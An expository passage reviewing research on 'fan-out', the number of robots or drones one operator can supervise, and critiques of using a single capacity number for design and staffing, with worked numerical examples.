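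## Whether one capacity number is a sound design metric

Critics of fan-out think it invites misleading comparisons. Someone who saw only that one pilot handled five aircraft and another handled 76 might think the second pilot was 15 times as capable, when the two had different jobs. But designers need a measure they can calculate quickly, and most of the alternatives to fan-out are slow.

Crandall and Cummings suggest that any set of measures for a robot team should reveal the limits of the operator and the robots, indicate how effective the whole team is, and predict results under untested conditions. They doubt that any one measure will be enough, because what counts as effective varies so much between fields.

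### What one number does well

Predicting fan-out takes little testing because a designer needs only one robot and one person at a time. Finding a plateau takes many sessions, and the result applies to only one version of the robots and the screen. A designer with ten ideas for a new screen can't repeat those sessions for each one.

The formula also helps a designer decide what to improve. Suppose the designer can afford one change to the office robot, which can be left alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. Better navigation would add 30 seconds to its neglect time, raising the predicted capacity to 150/30 + 1 = 6 robots. A better screen would take 10 seconds off each visit, raising it to 120/20 + 1 = 7. The designer should choose the screen, and that choice can be sound even if no operator ever manages seven robots.

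Experiments give some support to using one capacity number as a design metric. The predicted ranking of three-robot teams nearly matched the observed one, and interaction effort rose when Olsen and Wood gave people a smaller screen.

However, a large error leaves a comparison between two designs valid only if it affects both in about the same way. Suppose the better navigation would double the neglect time to 240 seconds. The formula then gives nine robots for the navigation and seven for the screen. But if operators come back after 90 seconds out of habit, they can control only four robots with the better navigation (90/30 + 1 = 4) and five with the better screen (90/20 + 1 = 5.5, rounded down). A designer who relied on the formula would pick the wrong improvement, because it overestimates the benefit of longer neglect times more than the benefit of shorter visits.

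### Two missions with the same robots

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, object that neither the basic formula nor the version with wait time includes a measure of mission performance. The threshold used to set neglect time keeps each vehicle's performance acceptable, but every vehicle can meet that threshold while the team is too large or too small for its mission.

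One reason is that the value of a lost robot varies between missions. The following numbers are invented, but they have the same general shape as the results of the object-collection study. Two missions use the same robots, screen and operators, but a robot is worth one object in the first mission and three in the second.

| Robots in the team | Objects collected | Robots lost | Score if a robot is worth 1 object | Score if a robot is worth 3 objects |
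|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 12 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |

The best team has six robots in the first mission and four in the second. Going from four robots to six brings in two more objects but loses one more robot, so six is better only if a robot is worth less than two objects. Going from two to four also brings in two more objects but loses only 0.3 more robots, so four is better until a robot is worth almost seven objects. If a robot were worth ten objects, the best team would have only two robots.

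Neglect, interaction and wait times are the same in both missions, so any formula based only on these times gives both the same answer, which can be right for at most one of them. Measuring the times more precisely wouldn't help. In practice, people might take more care with expensive robots, but then the times and the performance curve would both change, and the designer would have to measure them again.

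*Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2007), a book chapter by Cummings, Nehme, Crandall and Mitchell, relates the operator's performance to the cost of the mission. Nehme and Cummings describe the model as adding the cost of missed targets to the cost of operating the aircraft. A team with too few aircraft misses many targets, and one with too many costs too much to operate. The model treats the operator as a server in a queue, so it also accounts for aircraft that have to wait. It is meant to identify a range of team sizes that all do well, rather than one maximum.

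A range can be more informative than a single best size. Suppose there are 15 objects in the table's maze, each missed object costs one unit, and each robot costs 0.9 units to operate, ignoring losses. The total cost is then 8.8 units with two robots, 8.6 with four, 8.4 with six and 10.2 with eight. A team of six has the lowest total, but a team of two costs only 5 percent more. A manager who is short of robots would want to know this, but couldn't learn it from the best size alone.

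The drawback is that somebody has to assign a value to a missed target. Few people will want to do that if the targets are disaster victims. But anyone who picks six robots over four in the table is implicitly valuing a robot at less than two objects.

### Moments when several vehicles need help

An average also hides how often problems arrive together. Suppose each drone in a fleet needs its operator a tenth of the time, for example 30 seconds out of every 300. The basic formula gives ten drones, which would keep the operator busy all the time. If each drone needs help at random and independently of the others, the chance that at least two of n drones need it at a given moment is

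P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

where p is the share of time that one drone needs, here 0.1.

| Drones | Average share of the operator's time | Chance that two or more need help at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 8.1% |
| 6 | 60% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 26.4% |

A planner who accepts a 10 percent chance of such a clash can give the operator five drones, but only three if the acceptable chance is 5 percent. Both limits come from the same times that gave ten. They are a little too high, because a drone that has to wait still needs help, which makes the next clash more likely. They would be far too high in a storm that affected every drone at once.

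Bush (2015), in *Shared UAV enterprise operator pooling framework (SUAVE)*, uses queueing theory to calculate what he calls a "chance constrained" fan-out. A chance constraint is a limit on the probability that something goes wrong, such as a 10 percent limit on clashes. Bush studied how the US Air Force could fly more drones without a matching increase in staff. His scheme gives each drone whichever team of operators is available when it needs one, and he found that this performed better than assigning each drone permanently to one team. His method is also quick to calculate, which is one of the main advantages of the simple formula.

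The example above shows why sharing drones can help. If two operators have five drones each, there is a 16 percent chance that at least one operator has two or more drones needing help at once. If they share all ten, they fall behind only when three or more need help, and the chance of that is 7 percent. These figures leave out the time an operator needs to understand a drone that a colleague was just handling. In the Pittsburgh search experiments, pairs of people who shared 24 robots did no better overall than pairs who divided them.

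The order in which an operator handles problems also matters. *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* describes simulations of robots surveying an area. The robots covered ground much faster when the operator prioritized tasks that would return robots to autonomous work sooner, instead of taking requests in order of arrival. The scheduling method could also change the maximum number of robots one person could manage. A fan-out value therefore depends partly on the rule for ordering requests, which designers can change without modifying the robots.

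Some delays also matter far more than others. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) point out in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that getting to a high-priority task too late can be catastrophic. An average wait of 20 seconds might include many harmless delays and one that leads to the loss of an aircraft.

*Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapted the ideas behind fan-out into a model meant to predict operator overload in real time, based on the changing time pressure on the operator and eye tracking of where the operator is looking. In the simulation, drones suffered damage when they crossed hazard areas, and the software gave a warning when the model predicted that the operator would fail to prevent it. The warnings halved the damage rate, but the comparison group had no warnings at all, so the result doesn't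 show how much of this benefit a simple alarm near each hazard would have achieved.

A fixed fan-out can't give this kind of warning. *Teams* similarly says that fan-out isn't enough to decide when software should take over some of the operator's work. An operator with five drones may need no help for ten minutes and then need a lot.

### Leaving operators with time to spare

Whetten and colleagues argue against giving every operator as many robots as the fan-out formula allows. They think the aim should be better team performance, and that people may achieve it with fewer robots than they could handle.

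Their bomb-search experiment had 48 participants, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs. People in pairs each controlled over a third fewer robots than people working alone, and they also found the work easier. In the condition with both bombs and mines, they rated their mental activity 36 percent lower and the time pressure 27 percent lower. Nearly 69 percent of those in pairs rated their success as at least satisfactory, while three-quarters of those working alone thought they had been unsuccessful or somewhat unsuccessful.

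Whetten and colleagues conclude that lower fan-out doesn't always mean lower performance. But a pair of operators found well under twice as many targets as one person, so an employer might well keep one operator. When there were only bombs to find, a pair found an average of 7.1 and one person found 5. In the other condition, a pair found 30.5 mines, only 9 percent more than the 28 found by one person.

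Whetten and colleagues attribute the small gains to the task. Task saturation limited the search for bombs. Most of the mines lay near the entrances, where people had to clear them first, and the rest were scattered around the site. The search for mines therefore got harder and less relevant as it went on, which they call task diffusion.

They then used a simulation to find out what operators could achieve with spare attention. In the model, a robot's performance rises steadily while the operator works with it and falls steadily afterwards. Each robot needs a tenth of the operator's time, so the fan-out is ten. An operator with ten robots returns to each one just as its performance reaches its lowest point. With fewer robots, the operator can return to each one earlier and raise its performance above the usual peak.

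Whetten and colleagues define the operator's free capacity as

OFC = 1 − R/FO

where R is the number of robots in use. With five robots and a fan-out of ten, half of the operator's capacity is free. The team's total performance was highest at this point, so five robots got more done than ten. The pattern held when the researchers varied how much of the free time the operator spent on the robots.

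The size of this benefit depends heavily on the model's settings. An ordinary visit in the model brings a robot to only a tenth of its best performance, so extra visits can help a lot. If an ordinary visit brought the robot close to its best, extra visits would add little, and halving the team would probably reduce its output. The researchers acknowledge that the best amount of free time depends on their assumptions, and they left out errors and switching costs.

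The performance-based method gives a similar but less extreme result, since a team of four slightly outperformed a team of five in the earlier example. Spare time is useful if extra visits improve the robots' performance. In the object-collection maze, two-robot teams received extra attention, but it didn't make up for having fewer robots.

Too much spare time can also do harm. Slides from AFIT, the US Air Force's graduate school, list boredom, reduced alertness and loss of situation awareness among the effects of a low workload. When the workload is high, they suggest delaying or dropping some tasks. The evidence therefore supports leaving operators some spare time for busy moments, but it doesn't show that half their time is the right amount.

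Whetten and colleagues also simulated two operators with five robots each and compared them with one operator who had ten. The pair did better, even after the researchers deducted 20 percent for communication overhead. Whether the improvement justifies a second salary depends on the mission, and the simulation didn't include the monetary value of the improvement or the cost of the salary.

### Asking a different question

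Hancock, Mouloua and colleagues (2007), in *Provocation*, question the search for a ratio of operators to drones. They prefer one drone per operator and warn that pressure to assign more will lead to conflicting sensory input, overloaded decision-making and confused responses. As a general prediction, this doesn't fit the later studies of delivery drones and swarms, but it fits much better when each aircraft needs its own decisions, as in NASA's traffic simulation.

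Hancock and colleagues also point out that, at the time, a single drone needed a whole team to launch, control, recover and maintain it. Designers hoped for four drones per operator in the near term and perhaps hundreds later. A ratio of four to one could mean that four people do the work of sixteen, or that one pilot flies four drones while a dozen others look after them.

To interpret a ratio in a requirement or staffing plan, readers therefore need to know what the vehicles are doing, what counts as failure and which people the ratio leaves out. The NASA results, for example, support a higher ratio if failure means coming too close to other traffic than if it means circling too long after a task.

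Some researchers prefer to start with the work and then decide how to share it out. In a series of studies with expert operators, described in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) began by asking how many systems one operator can control and ended up asking how to distribute missions efficiently among operators and systems. *Teams* mentions the related question of how many people it takes to manage a fixed number of robots if those people can hand robots over to each other and adjust the robots' autonomy.

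Many organizations have a fixed number of robots and must decide how many operators to assign to them. A rescue service with eight robots needs to know whether to send one operator or two, not the most robots that one exceptional operator could handle. If one operator finds six victims with all eight robots and two operators find eight victims, the service has to decide whether the second operator could do more good elsewhere.

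*Teams* also reports a more radical view, that asking how many robots one person can control makes no sense when people use robots mainly to gather information. The search experiments give this view some support because operators missed many victims who had appeared on a camera. The number of robots an operator could keep moving is a poor measure of how much of the information anyone took in.

### Separate measures and whole curves

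Two systems can have the same measured capacity for different reasons. Suppose one person can control four robots with either system. In the first, every visit to a robot is slow because the controls are awkward. In the second, visits are quick, but people often help the wrong robot. A designer should fix the controls in the first system and the alerts in the second, but can't tell this from the capacity number alone.

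Crandall and Cummings divide measures into three groups. Interaction efficiency covers what happens while the operator works with a robot, and neglect efficiency covers what the robot does in the meantime. Attention allocation efficiency covers how well and how quickly the operator chooses which robot to help. The groups overlap. For example, the time a robot waits for the operator depends on all three, since it grows if visits are long, robots often need help, or the operator helps them in a bad order.

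Average times aren't enough even within one group. An operator who spends ten more seconds on a better route may save the robot a minute of driving, so a shorter interaction isn't always more efficient. The performance-based method accounts for this. In later work, Crandall and colleagues call neglect time and interaction time valuable but "not rich enough" to describe and predict many relevant aspects of a vehicle's behavior.

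According to the 2008 report on the same project, models using measures from only two of the three groups didn't have enough predictive power. Models using measures from all three did reasonably well when they also included the measures' random variation. The basic fan-out formula includes no measures from the third group.

By measuring how an operator divides attention, designers can look for the decisions that reduce a team's performance the most. Crandall and colleagues used their simulation to estimate the best way to choose which vehicle to help next in a team of eight. They searched only a simplified set of strategies because there are infinitely many. Designers could use the result to build an aid that suggests the next vehicle, but people in the alarm experiments did no better when software chose for them, and the aid would have to overcome that problem.

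These measures require recordings of people working with a whole team, so they can't replace fan-out at the start of a project, when no team exists.

Another option is to report the whole performance curve and list losses separately, as in the table of the two missions. Readers can then weigh performance against losses themselves. A fire service with cheap robots and an army with expensive ones could choose different teams from the same table. This option also requires many trials, but the quick estimate can reduce the number. If the formula gives five robots, a designer might test teams of three, five and seven. If seven performs best, the designer would then test nine, because the formula can underestimate as well as overestimate.

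### Fan-out as a limit or a guideline

Defenders of fan-out can reply that it is only an upper bound or a guideline, so many of these objections apply only to a stronger claim that nobody needs to make.

If fan-out is treated as an upper bound, it is compatible with the case for spare capacity, because a limit of ten robots isn't advice to use ten. The objection about simultaneous problems is also somewhat weaker, since those problems are one reason people fall short of the limit.

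But this reply doesn't account for predictions that are too low, such as the one from the two-robot teams in the object-collection study. The formula gives a true upper bound only if neglect time reflects what the robot can do, rather than how often an operator with little else to do chooses to interrupt it.

An upper bound also doesn't help much with choosing a team size. In the clash example, a limit of ten drones allows teams of three, five or six, and the right choice depends on how much risk the planner accepts. The two missions with different robot values have the same problem, because their best team sizes could both be below the same limit, and a planner couldn't use that limit to choose between them.

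Treating fan-out as a guideline answers more of the criticism. A designer who compares two screens using the same task, operators and performance threshold holds constant most of what makes the number unreliable. The value of a lost robot usually doesn't matter at this stage either, unless one screen makes losses more likely. But the number from that comparison isn't enough to decide how many operators to hire. That decision requires knowing how the team performs at several sizes, how serious a failure would be, and how often several vehicles will need help at once.
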